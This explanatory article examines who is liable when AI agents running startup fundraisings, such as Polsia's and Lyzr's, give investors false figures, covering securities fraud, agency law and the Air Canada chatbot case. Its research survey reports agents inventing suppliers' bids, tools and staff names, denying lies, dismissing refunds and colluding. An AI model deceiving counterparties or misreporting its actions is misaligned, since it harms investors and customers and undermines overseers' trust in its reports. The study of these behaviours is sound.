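# Who is liable when an AI agent misleads investors or counterparties

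## What does an AI agent do when it runs a financing, and what law applies?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on its own. Since 2025, a few startups have used AI agents to raise money. The agents write to investors, answer their questions and draft documents that help them decide whether to invest. An agent will eventually send an investor something false. US law has established rules for a company officer who misleads an investor, but the main fraud rule depends on what someone knew or intended, and the officer may never have seen the agent's message. Responsibility could then fall on the deploying company (the one that put the agent to work), a person inside it, the supplier of the software, or nobody.

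### Two financings in 2026

Polsia sells AI agents that build and run small online businesses. In May 2026 its founder, Ben Cera, who has no employees, announced that Polsia had raised $30 million at a $250 million valuation and that its own software had done nearly all the work. Chowdhry's *Polsia* quotes Cera's LinkedIn post, which says that the software ran the data room (an online collection of company documents for investors), briefed the investors and handled diligence, the checks investors make before they pay. Cera "joined the final calls". Noqta's *Polsia Raises $30M as Its AI Autonomously Runs 7,600 Businesses* (2026) quotes a stronger version: "I just showed up for signatures."

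The fullest account is in a fundraising adviser's newsletter, *The Closest Thing Yet to Sam Altman's One-Person Unicorn* (Schneider, 2026). It says the agent picked suitable investors, wrote to them, read the replies, booked the calls, prepared the data room and answered diligence questions, while anyone could watch the outreach on a public web page. Cera stepped in to sign the term sheet because that required a human. However, this account seems to rely on Cera's own, and neither Schneider nor Chowdhry quotes an investor on what the software did. True Ventures, a venture capital firm, lists Polsia as a portfolio company, which confirms that True invested (it had already done so that March) but not how the May round was run.

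People did more than the slogan suggests. Two months before the round, the founder, identified as Ben Broca in *The one-person unicorn*, told Garfinkle (2026) that he relied on a "virtual team" that could include a general counsel at a law firm and an outside infrastructure company. It is also unclear who negotiated the price. Polsia's Product Hunt listing, *Polsia*, described the software as "negotiating with VCs", whereas Schneider says Cera took part in the conversations that led to a signature.

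Polsia's revenue figure is also disputed. Cera's post put the company's "annual run rate" near $10 million. A run rate usually scales recent revenue of any kind up to a full year. Schneider gives the same number as annual recurring revenue (ARR), which should count only income that customers are expected to keep paying, such as subscriptions. An anonymous critique, *$30M for AISLOP*, alleges from Polsia's public data that the headline $9.7 million was one month of all cash flow multiplied by 12. It attributes about $1.9 million of that to customers' advertising money passing through and only about $4.6 million to subscriptions. The critique also calls the "real" ARR roughly zero because so many customers cancel within a year, but that stretches the term as far in the other direction. These are all allegations, and none of them shows that Polsia's agent gave the disputed figure to an investor.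 Still, loosely defined revenue figures are common in this market. Palazzolo, in *The New Fake Math of AI Startup ARR*, describes AI startups that pitch investors on "contracted ARR", meaning revenue that signed contracts could bring in once the company delivers the product.

Lyzr, which sells tools for building AI agents, made a more modest claim about a larger round. On July 9, 2026, Bloomberg's sources put the round at about $100 million and investors' interest at $400 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI agent startup Lyzr reportedly raising $100M at $500M valuation* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that an agent was handling incoming queries and writing investment memos, which explain why a fund should back a company. The claim that the agent fielded questions from more than 130 investors comes from Lyzr itself. The Next Web's *Lyzr used its own AI agent to help raise a $100mn round*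 describes the round as on track rather than closed and notes that no lead investor had confirmed the figures. Pulse 2.0's *Lyzr AI Raises $100 Million Series B* reports it as closed, quoting a LinkedIn post by the company. The two outlets also give the agent different names. Lyzr's post concedes that the agent "did not close the round either" and that people did, and both outlets describe the same division of labor.

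Both companies sell AI agents, so a story in which the agent raised the money is also an advertisement. Lyzr's co-founder Anirudh Narayan more or less admitted this about its previous round when he called the experiment "a great marketing channel" in an interview, as Vishwakarma reports in *'No pitch decks. No investor calls'*. Konrad (2026), in *Would You Trust AI To Help Raise Your Round?*, found "a bunch of humans in the loop" missing from a similar story about Boardy, a chatbot that introduces founders to investors and supposedly raised its own $8 million. Software probably now does much of the correspondence, while people settle the price and sign. That is enough to create the legal problem, because investors get many of their facts from correspondence.

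### From first contact to closing

A representation is a statement of fact, opinion or forecast made to someone who may rely on it. A financing involves representations from the first email onward. Lyzr's *The Fundraising Agent Playbook* (2025), a guide for founders who want to copy Lyzr's method, shows where in the process they occur.

The earliest representations are in the outreach. Lyzr sent investors to a web page that displayed annual recurring revenue of $1.5 million and a projection of $7 million by the end of the year. A forecast, including its date, is also a representation. Vishwakarma reports the same target with a date of February 2026.

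To answer investors' questions, Lyzr's agent draws on three sources: fixed instructions on what it may disclose, a searchable store of documents such as the pitch deck, and live connections to business systems such as Stripe, which processes payments. When an investor asks about revenue, the agent checks that it may share the figure, fetches the current number, looks up supporting material and writes an answer. An error can enter at any of these steps. The deck may be out of date, the instructions may define revenue loosely, or the model may combine two correct numbers into a false statement. Lyzr recommends software checks that answers match the company's own material, a record of every conversation and a weekly review by a person. Such checks catch invented facts but do little about mistakes in the material itself. For example, the model answer on revenue in Lyzr's guide claims growth of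 35 percent a month, but the evidence it cites is a rise in monthly revenue from $75,000 in one quarter to $125,000 in the next, which is about 19 percent a month. An agent given that answer could repeat the error to every investor who asked.

Published figures can differ even on how much a company has raised. One question Lyzr's chat page suggested to investors was how much funding it had raised so far. The guide, from November 2025, puts its Series A at $15 million, while The Next Web and Vishwakarma both put it at $8 million. Bloomberg's *Agentic AI Startup Lyzr Raises Funds at $250 Million Valuation* (2026) reports a further $14.5 million, but that came only in March 2026.

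The next steps are the memos and the data room. An investor who receives a memo may pass it to colleagues who never dealt with the agent and cannot tell which sentences a person checked. The data room holds the financial model and the list of shareholders, and Lyzr's agents can decide how much of it each investor sees. *Lyzr Used Its Own AI Agent to Raise $100 Million* (Ellison, 2026) quotes Jeff Barnes, head of Angel Investors Network, who objected to the whole arrangement. Barnes argued that diligence is supposed to be independent, so the company's own AI should not be the investors' main source of facts. Barnes has a point, although a founder answering the same questions would be no more independent.

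People handle the last stages, at least in Lyzr's scheme, which bars the agent from negotiating valuation, board seats and similar terms. The parties sign a term sheet, usually non-binding on the main points, and then a purchase agreement in which the company makes formal representations, for example that its financial statements are accurate. At closing the investors pay and the company issues the shares. The officer who signs the contract vouches for the statements in it, but may not be vouching for a number that the agent gave in a chat six weeks earlier and that nobody copied into the contract.

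### Which rules cover the sale

A fictional startup sells $20 million of its shares to a few venture funds. Its AI agent tells them that annual recurring revenue (ARR) is $9.0 million, which it calculated by multiplying the best month, $750,000, by 12. The books support only $6.0 million, or $500,000 a month. The funds value the company, including the new money, at ten times ARR, so they pay $20 million for 22 percent of a company they think is worth $90 million. At the true ARR, the same money would have bought 33 percent of a company worth $60 million.

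Federal securities law covers investments that count as securities, and shares are the clearest example. Under the test from *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.* (1946), courts treat a less familiar instrument as a security if people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. An ordinary bank loan or supply contract is normally not a security, so lenders and suppliers need other legal claims.

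A company that sells securities must register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or qualify for an exemption. Registration means filing a public document with audited accounts and many other required disclosures. The startup instead uses an exemption to make a private placement, an unregistered sale to selected investors. These investors are typically "accredited", meaning institutions or individuals above certain wealth or income thresholds. When all the buyers are accredited, the usual exemptions do not prescribe what the company must tell them, so the agent's answers may be much of what they know.

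(The agent can endanger the exemption as well. Under the most common one, Rule 506(b), a company may not solicit the general public. If its agent emails strangers, or any visitor can open its chat page, it may have to use Rule 506(c) instead and take reasonable steps to verify that every buyer is accredited.)

An exemption from registration gives no protection against a charge of fraud. Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 bars deceptive devices in connection with the purchase or sale of "any security", registered or not, and the SEC's Rule 10b-5 puts that ban into effect. To win damages under the rule, a private investor has to prove six things, which the Supreme Court set out in *Stoneridge Investment Partners v. Scientific-Atlanta* (2008):

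1. The defendant made a material misrepresentation or omission. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and overstating ARR by half should qualify.
2. The defendant acted with scienter, a guilty state of mind.
3. The misrepresentation had a connection with the purchase or sale of a security.
4. The investor relied on it.
5. The investor suffered an economic loss.
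6. The misrepresentation caused that loss, as opposed to, say, a general fall in the market.

Reliance is harder to prove in a private placement than on a stock exchange. Buyers of publicly traded shares can often invoke a presumption that the market price reflected the false statement. The startup's shares have no market price, so each fund must show that it actually relied on the $9.0 million figure. If the correct books were in the data room, the startup will argue that a professional investor should have read them.

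Courts have found in section 10(b) an implied private right to sue that Congress did not write into the statute. Only people who bought or sold securities can use it, so a fund that considered investing in the startup but declined has no claim under the rule. The SEC can bring civil cases without proving reliance or loss, and can seek penalties, repayment of profits and court orders. Federal prosecutors can charge willful violations as crimes. They can also charge wire fraud, even if the deal doesn't involve a security.

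### Falsehoods, half-truths and silence

Paragraph (b) of Rule 10b-5 covers untrue statements of material fact and omissions of material facts needed to keep other statements from being misleading. The U.S. Supreme Court settled the scope of the omissions provision in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024).

Macquarie owned terminals that stored, among other liquids, a heavy fuel oil with a sulfur content near 3 percent. In 2016 a United Nations shipping body adopted a 0.5 percent sulfur cap, effective by 2020, which Macquarie did not discuss in its public offering documents. In February 2018 Macquarie announced that customers had cut the storage they contracted for, partly because the market for that oil was declining, and its stock fell about 41 percent. Moab, an investor, argued that Macquarie's silence was fraud because an SEC regulation had required it to disclose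 the risk. The Court unanimously held that a pure omission, where the speaker says nothing and the circumstances give the silence no particular meaning, does not violate paragraph (b), even if another rule required disclosure. A half-truth, which is an accurate statement that leaves out a qualification that would change its meaning, does violate it. In Justice Sotomayor's example, a child who eats a whole cake and doesn't mention it to the parents has made a pure omission, while a child who tells them "I had dessert" has told a half-truth.

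The startup's revenue figure can take all three forms. "Our ARR is $9.0 million" is false. "Our March revenue annualizes to $9.0 million" may be correct arithmetic, but it is a half-truth if the agent leaves out that March was the best month and that the books support a figure a third lower. If the agent never touches on revenue at all, paragraph (b) does not require it or the company to raise the subject.

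That last protection does little for a company whose agent answers questions day and night, because every answer is a statement that may need qualifying. Even a cautious refusal can mislead. Lyzr's guide, for example, suggests that an agent share total revenue but decline to give figures for individual customers, which could hide the fact that one customer supplies most of the revenue.

In *Macquarie*, the Supreme Court did not decide whether an AI agent's message is a statement by anyone. It expressly declined to define "statements made" or to decide whether the rule's other paragraphs, on fraudulent schemes and practices, cover pure omissions. The coverage of Polsia and Lyzr contains no report of a lawsuit or regulatory action over what their agents told investors.

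### Four versions of the same false figure

The startup and everything its founder knows are invented, but its method of multiplying a single good month by 12 resembles what the anonymous critique alleges about Polsia. In each version below, the agent sends the same $9.0 million figure to the same funds.

| Case | The founder | The AI agent's log |
|---|---|---|
| A | Knew the figure was false | No reason recorded for choosing the figure |
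| B | Had ignored warnings about the agent | No reason recorded for choosing the figure |
| C | Had tested and supervised the agent carefully and had no warning | No reason recorded for choosing the figure |
| D | Had tested and supervised the agent carefully and had no warning | A line noting that the higher figure would help close the round |

The funds overpay by the same amount in all four cases, and their evidence of falsity, materiality, reliance and loss is identical. The cases differ only in the proof of scienter. In case A, a person knew the truth and did not correct the lie. In case B, the founder had reason to look and did not. In cases C and D, nobody at the company knew or suspected anything, and the only evidence of a motive in case D is a line of text that the software produced.

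## Do AI agents mislead people in business dealings?

Cases B, C and D assume that an AI agent will sometimes give investors a false figure without being told to. Case D also assumes that the agent may write down a motive. Experiments support the first assumption well. Written motives are much rarer, and researchers have found them more often with price-fixing than with plain misstatements of fact.

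### Errors, half-truths and useful falsehoods

An agent can make an error by inventing or misreading a fact. It can tell a half-truth by reporting only the flattering figures. It can also tell a useful falsehood, meaning one that it describes in its written reasoning as helping it reach its goal. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the deploying company can often keep that text, or a summary of it, in the agent's log.

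Errors, half-truths and useful falsehoods leave different evidence of scienter. After an error, the investor has to look for evidence that someone at the company knew the agent got figures wrong or ignored signs that it did. A half-truth gives the company more room to argue, since every sentence in it is accurate and software that checks answers against the books won't flag it. A useful falsehood comes with text that reads like an admission, but a court would still have to decide whether that text shows the intent of anyone the law recognizes. These differences matter much less for claims that don't require intent.

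### From a simulated trader to real shops

Researchers have known since 2023 that a model can deceive the people it works for. That year Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, had OpenAI's GPT-4 act as a trader at a simulated firm. The model traded on an inside tip and then hid the real reason for the trade from its manager. Because the scenario put the model under pressure to make money, the experiment did not measure how often models would do this in ordinary business.

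Andon Labs is a startup that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), its founders, Backlund and Petersson, had each model they tested manage a simulated vending machine. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent could not stock the machine, decided to close the business and emailed formal notice of the closure. When the simulation kept charging its $2 daily fee, the agent reported the charges as unauthorized. The agent was plainly confused, but a lender who received the closure notice would have been badly misled.

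By February 2026 some of the false statements had an obvious use in negotiation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the test's second version, which lasts a full simulated year, includes hostile suppliers and averages each model's score over five runs. Claude World, a website that summarizes Andon Labs' findings on Claude Opus 4.6, reports that the agent told one supplier it ordered more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you". The claim won a 40 percent price cut, but the agent had also bought from competitors, and it placed only one more order with that supplier. When negotiating over chips, the agent also cited competing quotes that appear nowhere in the simulation's data. The equivalent in a financing would be falsely telling one fund that another had offered a higher valuation.

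Andon Labs and Anthropic connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a small vending machine in Anthropic's office and told the model to make a profit (Willison, 2025, *Project Vend*). *Safety Report August 2025* (Andon Labs, 2025) states that by that month, seven machines at AI and related companies had more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. The agents, which ran on six different models, sometimes gave customers false information, for instance about the status of special orders. Andon Labs attributes most of this to errors that occurred because the correct information no longer fitted into the text the model could process at once or because the agent failed to check with a tool.

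It also reports cases that look more deliberate. An agent running on GPT-5 claimed to use a tool that filled an Amazon shopping cart for a person to approve. When a staff member asked whether it was lying, it denied any deception and gave a name and a list of inputs for the tool, which did not exist. Another agent, running on the smaller model gpt-oss-20b, told a customer from Andon Labs that a pricing team, including a compliance officer, reviewed its prices. When asked for the team's names, the model wrote in its reasoning that it had none, then made up four.

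That note shows that the model had no names to give, but not what its motive was. Andon Labs observes that practically all the deception it found involved inventing something to please a customer. The same eagerness to please often cost the shops money, as when an agent sold $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. In the simulations, however, agents deceived suppliers to make money. An agent that deals with investors could have both motives, because the answer that pleases an investor is often also the one that secures the investment. If it invented a compliance officer who had reviewed the company's accounts, the consequences would be far more serious than in a dispute over snack prices.

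Human review stopped at least one misleading message. A customer who pretended to have $1 million to spend asked a vending agent for new language-processing algorithms. The agent drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that presented the business as a company developing "an algorithm sourcing service", and a reviewer blocked it. Reviewing every message becomes harder as such businesses grow. The vending project had expanded into AI-run stores and cafes by June 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

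### How often, and how often on purpose?

Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes a study of 20 models that Soltes and Jung of Harvard Business School conducted with Andon Labs. Each agent started with $500 and ran a simulated vending business for a year, either alone or in a market of four. The researchers told the agents to maximize profit and neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct. Some agents passed off defects as normal product variation or invented company policies to avoid refunds. Soltes says the misconduct "was not an accident" and that the agents acted deliberately.

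The simulation charged agents for the text they generated while reasoning. According to their logs, they went from weighing refund requests to dismissing most of them, often without review. *Think Before You Lie*, a study summarized by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, similarly found that models became more honest when they had to reason before choosing between an honest option and a deceptive one. A company that limits its agent's reasoning to save money might therefore get more false answers, although neither study tested this on questions from investors.

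*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,583 emails that agents sent one another in the competitive version of the simulation. The emails came from 20 simulated years, with 13 models from several developers and usually four competing businesses in each run. A model first sorted the emails by type. A program then compared factual claims with the simulator's records, and a model read the reasoning that preceded each email.

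The researchers classed 12.6 percent of the emails (95 percent confidence interval, 8.9 to 16.6 percent) as misaligned, meaning that they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. About two-thirds of these, 211 emails, contained false factual claims. That is roughly a quarter of the 877 emails that made any factual claim, which is probably the more useful comparison for an investor who asks an agent for facts.

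The agents rarely stated an intent to deceive when they made false claims. The main classifier confirmed this intent in none of the 131 false claims for which reasoning was available, while two replacement classifiers confirmed it in four of 127 and five of 105. For the other types of misaligned email, mostly collusion, the main classifier confirmed intent in 33 of 87. This difference partly reconciles the study with Soltes's stronger language, which was about refunds and price-fixing. It also means that an investor who obtains the agent's log after receiving a false revenue figure may well find no motive in it, as in case C.

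Li and colleagues had only summaries of the models' reasoning, so their counts of intent are minimums. They also found 69 emails that raised no flag based on their text, but whose reasoning showed knowing misrepresentation. Some of these may have been half-truths, which the study could not measure well. Its fact check tested claims one at a time, and it classed accurate but misleading framing as "manipulation", a category that accounted for much of the classifiers' disagreement over interpretation. The study therefore provides the least evidence about half-truths, which may be the most likely way for a well-connected fundraising agent to mislead.

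The findings on payments are the closest to what an investor might ask about a company's accounts. Each agent could check any statement about a payment with a banking tool that listed its recent transactions. The agents still made 137 false claims about payments, and in 73 percent of those cases the agent had read the ledger within the previous simulated day. Of the 755 emails with at least one claim that a tool could verify, only 15.5 percent were written immediately after the agent had checked every such claim.

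Checking did not seem to help much, either. Claims that followed a relevant check were false 44 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for other claims. Agents may check more when a question is difficult, and the gap was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for claim type and model, so it probably doesn't mean that checking causes mistakes. Still, the finding gives investors less reason to rely on a design like Lyzr's, in which the agent fetches current revenue from a payment system before it answers, because an agent can have the right number and still make a false statement.

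Li and colleagues doubt that simple confusion explains the misaligned emails. Agents kept 57 percent of the promises to transfer money or goods that they made in those emails, but only 31.5 percent of such promises in neutral ones, so the senders of misaligned emails were evidently able to act on what they wrote. This argument is limited because only 58 of the 525 promises came from misaligned emails, and because an agent can carry out a transfer correctly while misremembering an earlier payment. Counterparties may care more that agents broke about two-thirds of their promises overall.

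Reported deception rates were much higher for sales pitches. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents built on models including GPT-5, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek bid for contracts. Their deception rate exceeded 84 percent even without explicit permission to deceive. Permission raised the density of deception in GPT-5's bids from 0.64 to 0.78 but did not make the agents win more often. These rates are not comparable with the 12.6 percent for business emails, because the tasks and definitions differ. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) also found strategic deception when agents bargained with incomplete information, and warned of the same risk when companies train agents to maximize financial returns. Both sets of results are relevant to a fundraising agent, because it answers factual questions and sells the company in the same conversation.

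### Do newer models do better?

Newer models have not become steadily more honest in Andon Labs' tests. The company had reported deception by Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in May, reported no deception by Opus 4.8, which also earned less. Twelve days later, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Fable 5 as a step back toward the earlier models. Andon Labs argues in that post that models find ways to rationalize bad behavior. If so, when an agent benefits from a false statement, its log may show it justifying the statement rather than admitting to deception.

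Claude Opus 5 invented supplier bids and ignored refund complaints in a vending test, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). It averaged $11,182 in its solo runs, the highest score at the time. TechFeed notes that Anthropic had just announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models. Both reports can be accurate, since a model may be honest across a developer's wide range of tests and still deceive when it is judged only by how much money it makes. The developer's general score is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave in a particular job.

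Li and colleagues found no relationship between a model's business ability and its rate of misaligned emails. Rates ranged from 3.5 to 38.1 percent, although some models sent as few as 21 emails. Rates varied far more among models from the same developer than among the developers' averages, so a company that replaces its agent's model with a newer one from the same supplier cannot assume that the agent will be as honest as before.

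*Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports an encouraging result from a later model, GPT-6-Luna. Agents running on this model had learned to collude with a partner by accepting its verdicts without the log that should have supported them. They accepted 50 of 60 verdicts this way, compared with 5 of 60 for fresh agents. When an auditor asked, however, they said the log had not arrived, and none lied to protect its partner. The test was exploratory and used a single model, but it suggests that an agent can break a rule and still be truthful about it.

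### How well do vending machines predict a financing?

An agent running a simulated shop is scored on its final balance, and a fundraising agent may have a similarly narrow goal, such as booking meetings or closing the round. But the simulated agent faces no lawsuit, and its company has no reputation to protect after the simulated year ends. A real company that deploys an agent has reasons to forbid false statements. The prompts that Li and colleagues could examine neither told agents to deceive nor told them not to, so their rates describe agents without such a rule.

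*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that AI models carried out fully unethical instructions far more often than people did. Prohibitions written for the specific task reduced the models' compliance with unethical requests but usually did not eliminate it, so such rules would probably help, but only in part. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) also reports frontier models assisting fraud. A founder who wants to mislead investors may therefore meet less resistance from an AI agent than from an employee.

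The models may also have treated the simulation as a game. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that the models in the July test, which included Opus 5, knew they were in a simulation. This could have made them behave worse than they would with real investors, because nobody stood to lose money, or better, if they expected researchers to read their messages. The real shops avoid some of this uncertainty, but customers at AI companies tried to trick the agents every day, which few investors would do.

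Investors also differ from the recipients in the simulation, because all the emails that Li and colleagues studied passed between AI agents. The odds that an agent would send a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high after it had received one. Human investors may be more honest than those agents, and they can ask for bank statements. On the other hand, misaligned emails were more common early in the simulated year, and a financing consists largely of first contacts. Falling revenue, which would put an agent under pressure like that in the 2023 trading experiment, had no detectable effect on the odds of a misaligned email. However, only 196 emails had enough revenue history for this test, so it could easily have missed an effect.

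Most evidence from ordinary use comes from individual incidents. Common Dreams reports that xAI's chatbot Grok told a user for months that human reviewers were considering the user's edits to an online encyclopedia, and gave ticket numbers for nonexistent review queues. According to the law firm Akerman, the evaluation group METR documented 44 incidents of misconduct by AI agents, more than half involving active deception. These reports show that deception also occurs outside vending simulations, but they can't be used to calculate how often, because nobody counted the honest exchanges.

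None of these studies followed an agent through a real financing. From the experiments, it is reasonable to expect that an agent corresponding with many investors will give some false answers, and these seem more likely to be errors than planned lies. The experiments don't support applying the 12.6 percent rate, or any other, to a startup's agent. A company that records every conversation, as Lyzr's guide recommends, could calculate its own rate of false answers by checking what the agent said against the company's books.

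## Whose statement is it: the company's, an executive's or the AI supplier's?

When an AI agent gives an investor a false figure, several parties could be liable. In the example, they are the startup that used the agent, the founder who runs the startup, the vendor that sold the agent, and the developer that built the underlying model. An investor can usually show that the statement was the startup's. Holding the other three liable is harder, and under Rule 10b-5 it often depends on what they knew.

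### Instrument or employee?

Agency law determines when one person's acts have legal consequences for another. It applies when a principal asks a legal agent to act on its behalf and under its control, and the legal agent consents. US courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars.

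Only a person can be a principal or a legal agent under the Restatement. Companies qualify because they can hold rights and owe duties, but software does not. Comment e to section 1.04 treats a computer program, "at present", as an instrumentality of the person who uses it. In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, DeMott, the Duke law professor who was the Restatement's principal drafter, puts such programs in the same class as typewriters, calculators and fax machines. If a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the user faces the same consequences as if any other machine had malfunctioned.

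This gives an investor a simple way to attribute the statement to the company. The startup's AI agent sent the $9.0 million figure on the startup's behalf, so the figure is the startup's statement, just as if the startup had faxed it. The investor doesn't have to show that anyone authorized that particular sentence.

A less direct way to hold the company liable is to treat the AI agent like an employee. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment, such as a salesperson's lies about a product. Apparent authority can extend the company's responsibility beyond those wrongs. According to *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, an actor has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes that the actor may act for the principal, and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did.

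DeMott discusses two cases that show how much depends on the principal's own conduct. In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), Albert Arillotta emailed CSX from a Recovery Express address and arranged to buy old railcars for scrap. The check for $115,757.36 bounced. Arillotta had no position at Recovery Express, which had merely shared its office and email system. The court held that an email address shows some connection with a company but not authority to buy railcars for it, because otherwise a night watchman with a company address could bind it to the same contracts as the president.

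In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), a record company hired singers to perform alongside its recordings so audiences could compare the two. The company had allowed its legal agent to promise payment only out of each recital's revenue, but the agent promised the singers unconditional fees, as was normal in the music business. The court held the company to those promises because the singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual limit.

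A startup that presents its AI agent as the contact for investors' questions is in much the same position as Edison. An investor can reasonably assume that the agent is authorized to state the company's revenue, even if the company has privately instructed it never to annualize a single month's figure. A promise of a board seat would be less likely to bind the company, because investors know that founders and boards normally settle such terms themselves.

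### When the AI agent exceeds its instructions

Treating an AI agent as the company's instrument can lead to a different result from treating it as an employee when the agent doesn't follow the company's instructions. Suppose the founder instructs the agent to quote only the annual figure in the books, but it quotes the best month's figure multiplied by 12.

An employee who did this would probably still be acting within the scope of employment, because answering investors is the job and a higher figure helps the employer. Section 7.07 of the Restatement excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer, traditionally called a "frolic". Applying this test to software would require a court to decide what the AI agent intended. In case D, the log's line about closing the round would help the investors show that the agent intended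 to serve the company. In case C, the log records no purpose. The test would also reward companies for deploying erratic software, because the easiest agent to disown would be one as confused as the simulated vending agent that announced the closure of its business.

The instrument route avoids this problem. DeMott writes that a malfunctioning program is not comparable to an employee on a frolic, so the company gains nothing by showing how far the program strayed. Apparent authority would also solve much of the problem on the employee route. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held an organization liable for what its representatives did with apparent authority, even if they did not act to benefit it. Either route should therefore make the message the company's in an ordinary investor dispute.

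The larger difference is that an employer can be liable for an employee's dishonesty as well as the employee's words. If a human fundraiser had knowingly invented the $9.0 million, the startup could be liable for fraud even though its founder knew nothing. A fax machine has no dishonesty to attribute to its owner, so although the instrument route makes the statement the startup's, an investor who alleges fraud must still find someone who knew the figure was false or, in most courts, was reckless about it. In case C there may be no such person, and the claim would then depend on the rules for imputing knowledge to a company.

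Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, reject some scholars' proposal to treat AI agents as agents in the legal sense. They argue that AI agents are "fundamentally software" and that law should not try to manage them through incentives and penalties meant for people. They would instead use agency law to identify harms to prevent, and would prevent some of them with APIs, the interfaces through which one program requests specific operations from another. An API can refuse a payment above a set limit, but it would do less about misstatements, since an email API can send a false revenue figure as easily as a true one. To stop the false figure, the company would need to check the content or have a person approve it.

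Desai and Riedl also mention a founder who honored the wrong prices their software had quoted to customers. A startup can't honor a false revenue figure as easily, because it would have to give the investors more shares or some of their money back, and the founder may resist both.

The instrument rule seems better for deciding whose statement it is. It does not depend on how sophisticated the AI agent is, and a company cannot improve its position by giving the agent more freedom.

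### Air Canada's chatbot

A Canadian tribunal considered this question in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares for a planned trip to a grandmother's funeral. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the discount afterward. But Air Canada's policy required passengers to apply before the flight, so the airline refused the refund.

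Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy, and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

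Air Canada's main argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been human, since employers are responsible for what their employees tell customers. The tribunal did not have to decide whether to treat the chatbot as an instrument or as an employee, but it called the chatbot part of a website, which sounds much more like an instrument.

The decision has limited weight elsewhere because the tribunal handles small claims, its decisions do not bind courts, and it apparently heard no evidence about how the chatbot worked. Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which does not require intent. According to Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me*, Moffatt needed to show a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. A venture fund would have more trouble than an airline passenger showing reasonable reliance if the correct figure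 was available. Moffatt could reasonably trust the chatbot without opening another page, but professional investors normally compare a startup's claims with its books.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has since put part of this reasoning into a statute. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, effective January 1, 2026. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The wording is broad enough to include a deploying company, a vendor and a developer.

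The ban mainly concerns causation. In negligence law, a defendant can sometimes escape liability because an independent event came between its carelessness and the injury. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an official analysis of the final bill, gives the example of a company that skips safety tests on navigation software for self-driving cars. The software misreads a road closure, and the car speeds up and injures a pedestrian. The company may not argue that the software's "decision" to accelerate was an independent cause, but the pedestrian must still show that the company designed or tested the software badly.

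The law was largely preventive. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no defendant who had won with an autonomy defense and cited Air Canada's argument as a failed attempt. It also states that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims. Business groups nevertheless worried that the bill would keep out evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so the legislature added subdivision (c), which expressly preserves such evidence.

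This makes the ban narrower than it first appears. A company can no longer argue that the AI did it, but it can still present evidence that nobody could have foreseen what the AI did. In many cases the two arguments will be nearly the same. The analysis of the final bill describes unforeseeability as an argument the bill seeks to rule out, yet the bill's text allows evidence of it, so courts will have to decide where the line between the two arguments falls.

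In case C, AB 316 would prevent the startup from blaming its AI agent in a California negligence suit, but the startup could still show how carefully the founder had tested the agent. A plaintiff alleging fraud would still have to prove a guilty mind. AB 316 allows a company to deny that anyone knew of a falsehood, because that denial disputes an element of fraud rather than blaming the AI. A state statute also cannot change what investors must prove under Rule 10b-5, which is federal law.

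### The FTC chairman and the hammer

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. He expressed a similar view at a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026. Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) reports that he called AI agents tools and said "the man who wielded the hammer" should face the consequences. He rejected the idea that agents "break loose" or "have wills and desires of their own".

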